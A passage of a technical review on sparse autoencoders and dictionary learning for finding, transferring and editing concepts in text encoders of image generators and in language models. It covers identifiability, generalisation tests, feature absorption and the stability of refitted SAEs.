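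SliderSpace provides somewhat more evidence on new prompts. Gandikota and colleagues trained sliders on "person" and applied them to "police", "athlete" and "dog", and the published pictures still show recognisable changes. They also fitted 64 general sliders to 8,000 captions and tested them on a set of about 30,000. With the sliders, the FID of SDXL-DMD, the distilled version of SDXL, improved from 15.52 to 12.12, close to SDXL's 11.72. The sliders therefore add useful variety on many captions outside the fitting set, but the FID does not show whether any one slider has the same effect across captions.

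### One dictionary for each text encoder

An SAE can provide directions for many concepts at once. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, train SAEs on token vectors from inside the text encoder. To remove or add a concept, the user writes a short prompt for it, and the software computes

x_steered = x + W_dec(λ · ENC(x_C))

where x is the embedding of the actual prompt, x_C is the embedding of the concept prompt, and ENC and W_dec are the SAE's encoder and decoder. A negative λ removes the concept. The vectors are added position by position, whatever words stand there.

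Kim and Ghadiyaram argue that generators differ in many ways but use only a handful of text encoders, so one SAE can serve all generators that share an encoder. Their experiments do not test this, because they use a separate SAE for each generator.

| Generator and task | Text encoder | Layer | Training prompts | Dictionary size | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unsafe content | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 10 of 12 | I2P | 3,072 | Measurements |
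| Stable Diffusion 1.4, photographic style | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 11 of 12 | About 4,000 style prompts | 49,152 | Pictures |
| SDXL-Turbo | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-G | 11 of 12 and 29 of 32 | I2P | 32,768 | Pictures |
| FLUX.1-dev | T5-XXL | 23 of 24 | I2P | 65,536 | Pictures |

"Trained only once" therefore means that one training run covers several concepts for a single generator. Even within Stable Diffusion 1.4, unsafe content and photographic style have separate SAEs.

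The training sets are also small. I2P is a collection of 4,703 user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Kim and Ghadiyaram report 400 million training tokens, but 10,000 steps of 4,096 vectors come to only 41 million. Even if every prompt fills all 77 positions of the CLIP encoder, I2P supplies about 362,000 vectors, so the SAE trains on each one more than a hundred times. Kamenetsky and colleagues trained their SAE on roughly 2,000 times as many vectors.

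On I2P, the share of images with nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%. However, the SAE was trained on these prompts, and a simple negative prompt, with no decomposition, already lowers the share to 0.74%. Four sets of adversarial prompts are a better test because the SAE had not seen them. People or programs wrote these prompts to get past safety measures, often with nonsensical text. The average rate of nudity on them fell from 87% to 4.3%, compared with 27% for the negative prompt and 5.75% for TraSCE, the best competing method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged. MACE, which retrains the generator, did better, at 1.7%. A concept learned from ordinary prompts therefore worked on very different ones, at least for removal.

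Violence was harder to remove. In an appendix, Kim and Ghadiyaram report that even with the layer that worked best, 44% of the images from 750 violent prompts still contained violence.

It is less clear that this success comes from the dictionary's separate entries. During training, only the 32 or 64 strongest entries can be active for a token. Kim and Ghadiyaram drop this limit when steering, because it removes information that matters for image quality and for removing the concept. Every entry with a positive activation then contributes, and they do not report how many there are. So the few strongest entries, which are supposed to isolate a concept, were apparently not enough to edit it well. Still, adding a multiple of the concept's own embedding worked worse in the published images, which suggests that the SAE contributes something.

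A good score on new prompts can barely test the dictionary, as a related method shows. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, trained an SAE on 57,000 texts, using layer 8 of the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They switched off the entries specific to 50 celebrities and tested the effect on 10,000 user prompts not used in training. The images hardly changed, with an FID of 0.91 relative to the originals, compared with 4.18 for the next best method.

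But Tian and colleagues use the SAE's reconstruction error to classify whether a prompt contains a target concept. Prompts without one skip the SAE, because imperfect reconstructions could alter ordinary images. The low FID therefore shows that this classifier recognises ordinary prompts, but it is little evidence of how well the dictionary describes them.

### Three claims about transfer

Researchers who say a decomposition transfers between models may mean that the same vectors work in another model, that the same method works after refitting, or that the two models contain matching concepts, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

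#### The same vectors in another model

Skierś and colleagues took directions from SDXL and added them to the conditioning in SDXL-DMD, a student model that imitates SDXL in only four steps but has lost much of SDXL's variety. The edits combined three random SAE directions. The FID measures the distance between the student's images and SDXL's.

| Concept | Directions from SDXL | Directions from SDXL-DMD | No directions |
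|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 25.48 | 26.35 | 37.55 |
| Cat | 19.72 | 19.94 | 38.79 |
| Dog | 24.06 | 25.13 | 50.25 |
| Monster | 95.05 | 99.63 | 103.95 |
| Person | 33.61 | 38.90 | 86.94 |

The vectors work in the student without refitting. In all five cases they do slightly better than the student's own, which Skierś and colleagues attribute to a richer set of variations in the teacher. Another possible reason is that the teacher's directions come from gradients towards SDXL images, and the FID also compares the results with SDXL images.

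This is a favourable case for transfer, because the student learned to imitate the teacher and reads the same kind of embedding. The FID also measures only the whole collection of images, so the added variety could lower it even if a direction made cats fluffier in SDXL and darker in SDXL-DMD. A more direct test would apply one direction in both models and compare the changes. The comparison also does not include random directions or directions from other concepts, either of which might restore some of the variety.

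For "cat", the SDXL directions made the student's images more varied, raising their coverage of the teacher's images from 12% to 52%, but the share of the student's images that fell within the teacher's range dropped from 23% to 14%.

PCA directions from SDXL lowered the FID for all five concepts in SDXL-Turbo, a second distilled version of SDXL. For "car", the FID fell from 67.36 to 55.50. Skierś and colleagues did not compare these directions with SDXL-Turbo's own.

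Moving directions between Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux is a harder test, because neither model was distilled from the other. Judging by the published pictures, Kamenetsky and colleagues' T5 directions seem to work in both. But Flux schnell depends much more on T5 than Stable Diffusion 3 does, so an edit may need a different strength in each model or fail in one of them. Kim and Ghadiyaram's case for reusing an SAE is therefore reasonable, but the SAE needs to be tested on each new generator.

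#### The same method after refitting

ELROND also finds directions in FLUX schnell, using new gradients in that model's own conditioning. Skierś and colleagues show pictures of different car styles, dog breeds and human poses, but do not report how often the directions succeed or fail. The SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-dev examples in *Concept Steerers* also show a method being refitted to another model, since each uses a newly trained SAE.

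Refitting is useful for editing images in a new model, but it provides almost no evidence that the models share structure. PCA returns axes for any set of vectors. If a generator responds to its prompt at all, some changes to the conditioning will have visible effects, some of which people can name. Finding a direction for "lying down" in two models therefore does not show that either model represents it as a separate component.

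#### Matching concepts in different text encoders

*ELROND*, *SliderSpace* and *Concept Steerers* do not test whether concepts in one text encoder's conditioning match those in another's. None of them fits a shared dictionary for this purpose or learns a translation between two encoders. The closest evidence on conditioning is that Conceptor's word lists for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, which have different encoders, partly agree.

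Work on the generator's internal activations has only proposed such a comparison. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the image activations of FLUX.1 Schnell. They suggest using crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models, to find concepts that Schnell and FLUX.1 Dev share, but they have not done so. The comparison would also be limited to image activations in two closely related generators. In their own results, a dictionary entry for anime style changed images for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect on "A person", so two entries could match on one prompt and behave differently on another.

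A partial test could use existing models. The dictionary size in *Concept Steerers* implies that the SDXL-Turbo SAE takes the outputs of both CLIP encoders as one vector, with 768 numbers from one and 1,280 from the other. Each dictionary entry therefore has a part for each encoder. If an entry represents a concept that both encoders share, editing either part alone should change the image in a similar way. Kim and Ghadiyaram do not report this test. It would be an easy case, since both encoders learned to match captions with images.

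CLIP and T5 differ much more. They split words differently and place a word's meaning at different positions, so a comparison would first have to establish which vectors correspond. A learned translation between them can then look better than it is. If it computes each number in the second encoder as a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers from the first, it can fit 2,048 independent examples exactly, even when the pairs are shuffled so that "red car" in one encoder goes with "snowy street" in the other. The translation would therefore have to be tested on concepts it had not seen, because a good fit on the training pairs would not show that it works.

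## Why a close fit can miss the underlying concepts

A close fit can also mislead within a single encoder, even one that really does build its embeddings by adding concepts together.

Suppose that "beach" and "sunset" always occur together in the fitting prompts and jointly contribute (4, 2) to the embedding. At least three decompositions reproduce every prompt equally well, but they disagree about a beach without a sunset:

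| Decomposition | Vectors | Prediction for a beach alone |
|---|---|---|
| One merged entry | beach-and-sunset (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| First split | beach (4, 0), sunset (0, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Second split | beach (1, 5), sunset (3, −3) | (1, 5) |

If the encoder is additive, a single prompt with a beach and no sunset is enough to separate the two concepts, because it gives the vector for "beach", and subtracting that from the combined vector gives the vector for "sunset". More prompts with both words would not help, whether they were used for fitting or held out for testing.

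*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the same pressure with an example from everyday language. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree in a field, they would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so they might as well have started with separate words for the tree and the sidewalk.

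### Changing the dictionary without changing the fit

A second ambiguity remains even when the data contain every combination. Let the columns of A be the concept vectors and let z hold the amount of each concept in a prompt. For any invertible matrix M,

Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

The dictionary AM with amounts M⁻¹z gives the same embedding as A with amounts z for every prompt, including prompts not used for fitting. We therefore can't use reconstruction error to distinguish the two dictionaries, however many prompts we collect.

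For example, we can keep "beach" = (4, 0) but replace "sunset" = (0, 2) with "beach sunset" = (4, 2). The amounts change as follows:

| Prompt | Amounts of beach, sunset | Amounts of beach, beach sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Beach only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Sunset only | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Sparsity gives a reason to prefer one dictionary over the other. The original dictionary needs two entries for a prompt with both concepts, and the new one needs two for a sunset alone. If more prompts contain both concepts than only a sunset, the new dictionary is sparser on average, although few people would choose it. Forbidding negative amounts rules out the new dictionary here, but a larger dictionary could hold all three entries.

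With hundreds of concepts, most choices of M would make nearly every amount nonzero, so requiring sparsity rules them out. But which of the remaining dictionaries gives the sparsest amounts depends on how often the concepts occur together in the fitting data.

### Knowing the dictionary and finding it

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separate two problems that the word "recovery" tends to blur. In the easier one, we already know the dictionary W and want to find which concepts are active in an embedding y. Sparse coding solves

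minimise ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

over the amounts h, starting afresh for each embedding.

Suppose that at most k concepts are active and that two different sets of amounts, h and h′, give the same embedding. Then W(h − h′) = 0, and h − h′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. The amounts are therefore unique only if the dictionary W sends no such difference to zero. With noisy data, W must also roughly preserve the length of these differences.

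A dictionary might contain the concepts beach (4, 0), sunset (0, 2) and postcard (4, 2). If only one concept can be active, the embedding (4, 2) must be a postcard. If two can be active, it could equally be a beach with a sunset, because those vectors also sum to (4, 2), and no algorithm can determine which is correct from the embedding alone.

The number of dimensions needed depends on how we read the concepts out. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions and that a linear readout, which computes each amount as a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, needs about 20,000. Both figures come from formulas whose unknown constants are set to 1. In their simulations, sparse coding began to succeed at about twice the formula's value, which would be about 1,840 dimensions here. T5's token vectors, with 4,096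 numbers, would be long enough for sparse coding but not for linear readout. However, the sparse-coding estimate assumes that the concepts' directions are close to random, which probably isn't true of an encoder's vectors for "red" and "orange".

Finding W itself is harder and requires varied data. Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for embeddings that are exact sums of at most K concepts. If the data contain every combination of K concepts, in sufficiently varied amounts, any dictionary of the same size and sparsity that reproduces the embeddings exactly must be the original, up to the order of its entries. A smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K entries for one input. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that add entries that merge concepts.

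It also requires extreme variety. A list of 1,000 concepts has about eight trillion combinations of five. A second theorem requires much less variety. Each concept in any pair must sometimes occur without the other, but the theorem guarantees approximate recovery only of the most common concepts.

Peng and colleagues tested its predictions with SAEs on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-entry SAE had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. This is good evidence that sparse dictionaries find something that different samples share. But a match required a cosine of only 0.7, so two matching directions could be about 45 degrees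 apart.

### A pair that never occurs in training

An SAE uses one trained encoder to compute the sparse code for every input in a single pass, instead of solving the sparse-coding problem separately for each input. This shortcut is called amortised inference, and the accuracy it loses is the amortisation gap. Barin-Pacela and colleagues asked whether this gap grows when familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

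The smallest test has three concepts and two-dimensional embeddings. The training data pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pair the first with the third. Each concept's amount varies between 0 and 1, and the task is to detect when the first concept's amount exceeds 0.5.

Suppose the three vectors point 120 degrees apart and the first is twice as long as the others. A straight line can then separate the training examples perfectly. On the new pair, however, the same line gives the wrong threshold, which rises from 0.5 to 1 as the amount of the third concept rises from 0 to 1. The line is therefore 75% accurate on that pair, and more training examples of the old pairs would not help.

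Sparse coding with the correct dictionary can identify the new pair, because the three vectors divide the plane into three sectors and an embedding's sector shows which two concepts are active. The SAE failed on the new pair, even with full supervision. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues enlarged its encoder, it recovered the amounts almost perfectly for the training pairs but still assigned every example of the new pair to one of the training pairs.

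The larger experiments used 50 to 10,000 concepts, usually with ten active at a time. In training, the first concept appeared with only half of the others, and the test combined it with the other half. To measure recovery, Barin-Pacela and colleagues matched each learned entry to a true concept and averaged the correlations between their amounts, so a score of 1 means full recovery.

With the true dictionary, sparse coding detected the first concept in new combinations with about 97% accuracy at every size. Its recovery score stayed at 0.95 or higher according to the main results, although the conclusion gives 0.83 as the minimum. So new combinations are not inherently a problem when the dictionary is known.

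Learning the dictionary was harder. The classical method, DL-FISTA, alternates between sparse coding with the current dictionary and improving the dictionary. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, against 83% for a linear readout. By 10,000 concepts, its recovery score had fallen to about 0.3 and was about as low for familiar combinations as for new ones, which suggests that the dictionary was poor rather than that new combinations were especially difficult.

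More data helped DL-FISTA but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts, its recovery score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. Two types of SAE levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, and a third fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1, even with 100,000 examples.

### Wrong directions or a poor encoder

To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. Recovery hardly changed for most SAEs, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4, which suggests that the encoder was not their main problem. DL-FISTA, using its own dictionary, scored 0.75 to 0.95. The SAEs' concept vectors had roughly the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, which sparse coding can't correct.

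TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest amounts, do not fit this conclusion. With 100 concepts, their vectors had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and sparse coding with that dictionary apparently reached a recovery score of 0.87 on new combinations. Yet only about half of the entries that the SAE's own encoder activated were correct, so the encoder seems to be the larger problem at this size. The results at larger sizes are unclear, because the text reports that the good directions disappear, while one figure's caption gives a cosine above 0.9 throughout.

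Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that neither DL-FISTA nor the SAEs found good directions with 5,000 concepts; cosines were roughly 0.2 to 0.35. A ReLU SAE activated about 120 entries per input, of which on average only one was correct. They conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem.

A shortage of data may explain part of this result. The experiments that varied the number of concepts used 5,000 training examples with ten active concepts each, so each concept occurred about ten times when there were 5,000 concepts and only about five times when there were 10,000. When DL-FISTA succeeded with 100 concepts and 1,000 examples, each concept occurred about 100 times. The experiment with more data tested only the small dictionary size, so it doesn't show whether DL-FISTA would recover a large dictionary with enough examples. Scarcity is less likely to be a problem for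 Kamenetsky and colleagues' SAE on T5, which had millions of activations per entry on average, though rare entries may still have had few.

### The same methods on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried these methods on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows the true concepts in these models, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on each method's output and measured how well it sorted texts from eight datasets, such as product reviews and news articles.

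| Model | Raw activations | SAE | DL-FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat raw activations on six. The experiment shows that per-example sparse coding is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. But DL-FISTA's advantage over raw activations is below 0.2 points on both Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, and on Pythia-70M it is about the size of the error margin.

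The classifier's training and test texts came from the same datasets, and the test did not hold out any combination of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public natural-language benchmark that does hold out combinations. The failure on new pairs has therefore been shown only on synthetic data, and it remains a plausible prediction for real models.

### What the training objective prefers

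Even a perfectly trained dictionary can have strange entries, because some arrangements of concepts give a lower training loss than others. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the standard loss, which includes a penalty on the sum of the amounts of each entry used. The amounts cannot be negative, and every entry has length 1.

If dogs are at (2, 0) and labradors at (2, 1), a person might want a "dog" entry along (1, 0) and a "labrador" entry along (0, 1) that adds what is special about the breed. Representing a labrador then takes 2 of the first entry and 1 of the second, a total of 3. A single entry along (2, 1) fits equally well with a total of only √5, or about 2.24, so the penalty is smaller.

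The objective therefore favours a dedicated labrador entry, and the "dog" entry stops responding to labradors. Researchers call this feature absorption. If every breed gets its own entry, no general "dog" entry remains, which is called feature splitting. Dorrell concludes that neither is evidence that the network lacks a general concept of dogs.

The same arithmetic applies to any combination, because the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths. With enough entries, the dictionary with the lowest sparsity penalty gives each distinct direction in the data its own entry. An SAE fitted to the whole embeddings of 1,500 prompts could in principle use one entry per prompt. It would be extremely sparse and fit almost perfectly, but contain no reusable concepts.

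Dorrell derives a condition that the entries of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. In words, if one entry is off, the others must still be free to vary over enough of their usual range. In particular, no entry may be active only when another is. The formula for entry d is

−cos(θ_d) ∈ conv{ z̄⁽ⁱ⁾ / |min z̄| : z_d⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0 }

The left side lists the negative cosines between entry d and all the entries. On the right, z̄⁽ⁱ⁾ contains the amounts for input i minus each entry's mean, and the division rescales them so that an inactive entry equals −1. conv means all weighted averages of the listed points, which come only from inputs where entry d is inactive.

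For two entries that are sometimes off together, d and e, the condition reduces to

1 − cos θ ≤ (largest amount of e while d is off) / (mean amount of e)

Suppose e is "labrador" and d is "dog". If "labrador" never responds while "dog" is off, the right side is zero, so the condition holds only if the two entries point in exactly the same direction. After absorption, "dog" is off for labradors. If labradors make up a tenth of the data and all have the same amount of "labrador", the right side becomes 10. The left side cannot exceed 2, so the condition holds easily.

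Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about hierarchies. In one of their tests, the best entry for "text begins with the letter a" got worse as the SAE grew, which looks like splitting, but improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more active entries. This is compatible with Dorrell's result because the objectives differ. Peng and colleagues' SAEs limit the number of active entries but don't penalise using a second one within that limit, so a general entry and a specific one can be active together. Splitting therefore depends partly on how a method enforces sparsity.

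### A dictionary on unfamiliar text

Dorrell also used the condition to test an existing SAE with 24,576 entries, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On new text from that collection, about 3,700 entries were active often enough to test, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. There were no violations on English Wikipedia either, but there were some on German and French Wikipedia and on computer code.

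In one violation, an entry for words such as "as" and "like" responds on French Wikipedia only when an entry for foreign words is also active, although on the web pages it almost always responded without the foreign-word entry. The foreign-word entry responds to foreign words within English text, such as "résumé", so it is active almost all the time on French Wikipedia. A narrow prompt family could have the same effect on an SAE trained on varied prompts. If every prompt describes a girl, any entry for "girl" is always active, and every other entry appears to depend on it.

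Two further tests had more mixed results. The first checks each of the 25 entries closest to failing against groups of up to 100 others. The second checks whether the SAE's reconstruction errors contain patterns that an optimal dictionary would have captured, and a ratio above 1 counts as a failure.

| Test text | Entries failing the group test | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText, C4 and English Wikipedia | 0 of 25 | 0.19–0.35 |
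| The Pile, a mixed collection | 0 of 25 | 0.45–0.81 |
| German and French Wikipedia | 0 of 25 | 0.19–0.35 |
| Code | 2 of 25 (3 for Python alone) | 1.0–1.9 |

Code fails all three tests, while German and French fail only the test on pairs. The broad trend supports Dorrell's claim that SAEs fail more as the data becomes more distant, but the ranking of the datasets differs between the three tests.

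A failure is also more informative than a pass, because a pair can pass on the basis of a single token where one entry is active and the other is off. When Dorrell applied the SAE to other layers of GPT-2 Small, it produced 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. Yet at layer 10 the SAE's reconstructions were worse than predicting the mean activation. The pairwise test barely detected this breakdown, which was obvious from the ordinary reconstruction error.

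### Lists of labelled concepts

Only some of these problems affect El Harzli and colleagues' method, which amounts to the regression X ≈ VZ. The labels fix the table Z, so the regression fits only the concept vectors V. An arbitrary matrix M can no longer mix the concepts, because that would change Z. V can still vary without changing the fit, but only by adding a matrix N for which NZ = 0.

Concepts that always occur together are still a problem. If "beach" and "sunset" only appeared together, they would have identical rows in Z, so we could add any vector to one concept's vector and subtract it from the other's without changing the fit. The ambiguity about removals in the hair-and-eyes example has the same cause.

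If labels record only whether a concept is present, the fitting prompts may not determine the prediction for a new pair. Suppose the fitting prompts contain beaches with sunsets and sunsets with dogs, and we want to predict a dog on a beach. We can add any vector t to the vectors for "beach" and "dog" and subtract it from the vector for "sunset". The predictions for both fitted pairs stay the same, but the prediction for the new pair changes by 2t. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use this three-concept design, except that their concepts vary in amount. If we knew those amounts, ordinary regression would find all three vectors. With presence labels, adding a few prompts that contain only one of the concepts would be enough to find them. In the hair-and-eyes example, the three fitted pairs do determine the additive prediction for the fourth, so it matters which combinations are fitted.

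Splitting and absorption largely disappear in El Harzli and colleagues' method. It uses no sparsity penalty, and if the labels mark every labrador as a dog, the model has to use the "dog" vector for labradors. But if someone labels those prompts only as "labrador", the labelling itself introduces absorption.

The amortisation gap doesn't apply to the version that El Harzli and colleagues trained, because it has no encoder, but it could affect their proposed version with one. The supervised SAE's failure on three concepts suggests that naming the concepts does not train an encoder to recognise them in new combinations.

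Labels also cannot supply interactions. We could add an entry for "beach and sunset together", but we cannot determine its vector unless the pair occurs in the data. The synthetic embeddings of Barin-Pacela and colleagues contain no interactions, because they are exact sums by construction. The true dictionary's success on new pairs therefore shows what is possible if an encoder is additive, but it does not show whether T5 or CLIP is additive. The vector at "pool" is a clear exception to additivity, because the word's meaning changes next to "table".

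### Useful without being unique

A dictionary can still be useful if it is not unique. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that neither a good reconstruction nor a recognisable label shows that a method has found the intended concepts, but they note that dictionary entries support useful detection and editing in particular settings. Kim and Ghadiyaram's SAE, for example, removed most nudity from images generated from prompts it had not seen, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether another dictionary would have worked as well.

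The reply is right for any task on which the competing dictionaries agree, such as swapping hair colour in the hair-and-eyes example. A dictionary can also be reliable for detecting a concept but not for editing it. Peng and colleagues show that if one concept occurs only with another, different vectors can have exactly the same pattern of activity.

In the earlier example, "dog" = (2, 0) and "labrador" = (0, 1) add up to (2, 1). If we replace the labrador vector with (−1, 1) and raise the amount of "dog" in labradors from 1 to 1.5, the sum is still (2, 1). Both dictionaries activate "dog" for every dog and "labrador" for every labrador, so they are equally good detectors. But if a user adds the labrador vector to an ordinary dog at (2, 0), the first dictionary gives (2, 1), which is the correct vector for a labrador, while the second gives (1, 1), which has only half the original dog component.

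## Tests of sparse autoencoders on new data, repeated fits and random controls

Most of the hard tests of SAEs have used language models and image encoders, and only one of the studies below involves an image generator's conditioning. T5 and CLIP's text encoder also process text, so a weakness in how SAEs learn may well recur in them. The exact figures won't apply to these encoders, because they depend on the network, the layer, the training text and the dictionary size. Tests on language models also can't show how an image generator would respond to an edited embedding. They are more informative about the scores that researchers use. If a partly random dictionary scores almost as well as a trained one on a language model, a good score on T5 vectors means little until someone has tried the random dictionary there too.

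### One concept in five kinds of question

Dorrell tested how well an SAE describes unfamiliar text as a whole. People who want to detect or edit one concept need the entry they chose on one kind of input to work on others. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using answerability, which is whether a language model has the information to answer a question. They used five datasets in which questions are unanswerable for different reasons.

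| Dataset | Test questions | Why some have no answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | The passage does not contain the answer |
| IDK | 484 | The same, in a similar style |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes/no question comes with a passage from a similar example |
| Equations | 2,000 | The last equation contains a variable without a value |
| Celebrities | 600 | The question asks the age of someone with an invented name |

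Heindrich and colleagues used Gemma 2 and ready-made SAEs with about 131,000 entries for layers 20 and 31. They recorded every entry's activation at the last token of each of 2,000 SQuAD examples and used cross-validation to find the entries that best predicted answerability. For each of the best entries, they fitted a scale and an offset, then applied the resulting one-entry classifier to the other datasets. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on Gemma 2's raw activations for the same examples.

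On SQuAD, the best entries reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and the probe about 0.9. Neither was reliable on the other datasets. At layer 31, several entries and the probe did well on the equations. A few entries matched the probe on IDK, and some did fairly well on the celebrities, where the probe did badly. The entries did poorly on BoolQ. Most results were worse at layer 20. Probes trained on ten different samples from SQuAD pointed in similar directions, but their accuracy on unfamiliar datasets varied strongly.

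Combining up to five entries improved accuracy on SQuAD, but elsewhere it did not beat the best single entry. Five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt hardly affected either method, but changing the kind of question caused problems.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each of the other datasets separately, they found entries with above 80% accuracy every time, but these were not the entries the SQuAD search had picked. Luck does not explain these accuracies, because if all 131,000 candidates were unrelated to the labels, the best would reach only about 60% on 484 questions.

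Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search misses entries that generalise. Alternatively, no single entry for answerability may exist. An entry that responds to famous names would sort the celebrity questions well but be useless for equations. Similarly, a vector for "red" that works on cars but fails on hair would leave it unclear whether a general vector for "red" exists.

### The same classes in new styles

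Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. They trained SAEs on the outputs of three image encoders (DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet) for ImageNet photographs. They then trained one linear classifier on the SAE's activations and another on the raw outputs to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested the classifiers on pictures of the same kinds of objects in other forms. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the SAE.

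| Test pictures | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own validation set | +0.61 | +2.18 | −1.86 |
| New photographs | +0.46 | +2.38 | −2.23 |
| Sketches | +1.20 | +0.33 | −3.38 |
| Deliberately hard photographs | +3.64 | −2.51 | −2.39 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | −8.84 | −1.77 | −4.13 |

In the four unfamiliar sets, the SAE helps in only five of twelve cases, and its average effect is negative for all three encoders. Olson and colleagues call the gains over the raw outputs striking, but they acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on raw outputs. It is fairer to say that the SAEs for DINOv2 and CLIP kept most of the class information and sometimes made it slightly easier to use.

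This is also an easier test of a dictionary than answerability. A classifier that uses every entry can undo almost any mixing of concepts by giving the mixed entries suitable weights, so it can succeed even if no entry represents anything in particular. Heindrich and colleagues' classifier uses only one entry, so it cannot correct for mixing in this way. Answerability also changes form from one dataset to the next, whereas a sketch of a whale is still recognisably a whale.

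A second experiment does look at single entries. The ImageNet classes belong to a hierarchy, so Olson and colleagues could check whether the classes that activate an entry make up a broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Across all layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE entries covered such a category almost perfectly. Only 6 of 491,520 random vectors did, and none of DINOv2's own 61,440 output numbers did. The trained SAEs clearly beat this control, although only about one entry in a thousand succeeded. Unlike the random vectors, the SAE entries were also trained to be active rarely, which would probably help an entry pick out a small group of classes.

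Olson and colleagues also tested an SAE on image conditioning, training it on the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. They kept about a tenth of its entries, those that respond to nouns, adjectives and adverbs in captions. For each, they generated pictures with and without its vector added and had a vision-language model name the difference. The labels included "desert", "neon" and "elderly".

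To check the labels on separate pictures, Olson and colleagues used CLIP similarity for 100 prompt-attribute pairs. The similarity between picture and prompt fell from 0.264 to 0.216 after steering, and rose to 0.228 when they added the attribute to the prompt. The rise was statistically significant, so the labels seem to describe some of the change, but it recovered only a quarter of the drop. They do not report how well the unsteered pictures match the longer prompt, or the effect of steering in a random direction.

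Stable Diffusion 3.5 was much harder to steer. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of the model's three text encoders and found that many of the SAE's entries had no clear meaning, though they show a few pictures that changed as intended. This is weak evidence, but it suggests success with one small CLIP encoder may not extend to the longer, mixed conditioning of newer generators.

### Fitting the same SAE twice

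Refitting tests whether a second run on the same kind of data gives the same dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that it does not. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites that paper for the finding that two SAEs can describe the same input with very different sets of active entries. It also cites work by Song and colleagues, who consider the dictionaries of TopK SAEs fairly stable. Both can be true because two SAEs with the same concept vectors can still represent the same input with different active entries, as in the beach, sunset and postcard example above.

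Nelson and colleagues therefore measure both. They pair each entry of one dictionary with exactly one entry of the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity, and report the average cosine. For a given input, they then divide the number of entries active in both SAEs by the number active in either. With 40 active entries in each SAE, an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 are shared.

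They change the standard TopK SAE in three ways:

- *Negative amounts.* An ordinary SAE needs separate entries for opposites such as "more light" and "less light". The new version can use one entry in both directions.
- *An angle penalty.* Training discourages similar vectors among the entries that respond most strongly to the same input. For two entries with cosine c, the penalty is c², which is 0 at right angles and 0.25 at 60 degrees.
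- *A better encoder.* The encoder refines its choice of active entries in five steps instead of making it in one.

On synthetic data made from 4,096 known directions, the combination raises the average cosine between two runs from 0.606 to 0.999 and the overlap from 0.113 to 0.997. It works less well on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and from DINOv2. Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

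| Version | Pythia: error | Cosine | Overlap | DINOv2: error | Cosine | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
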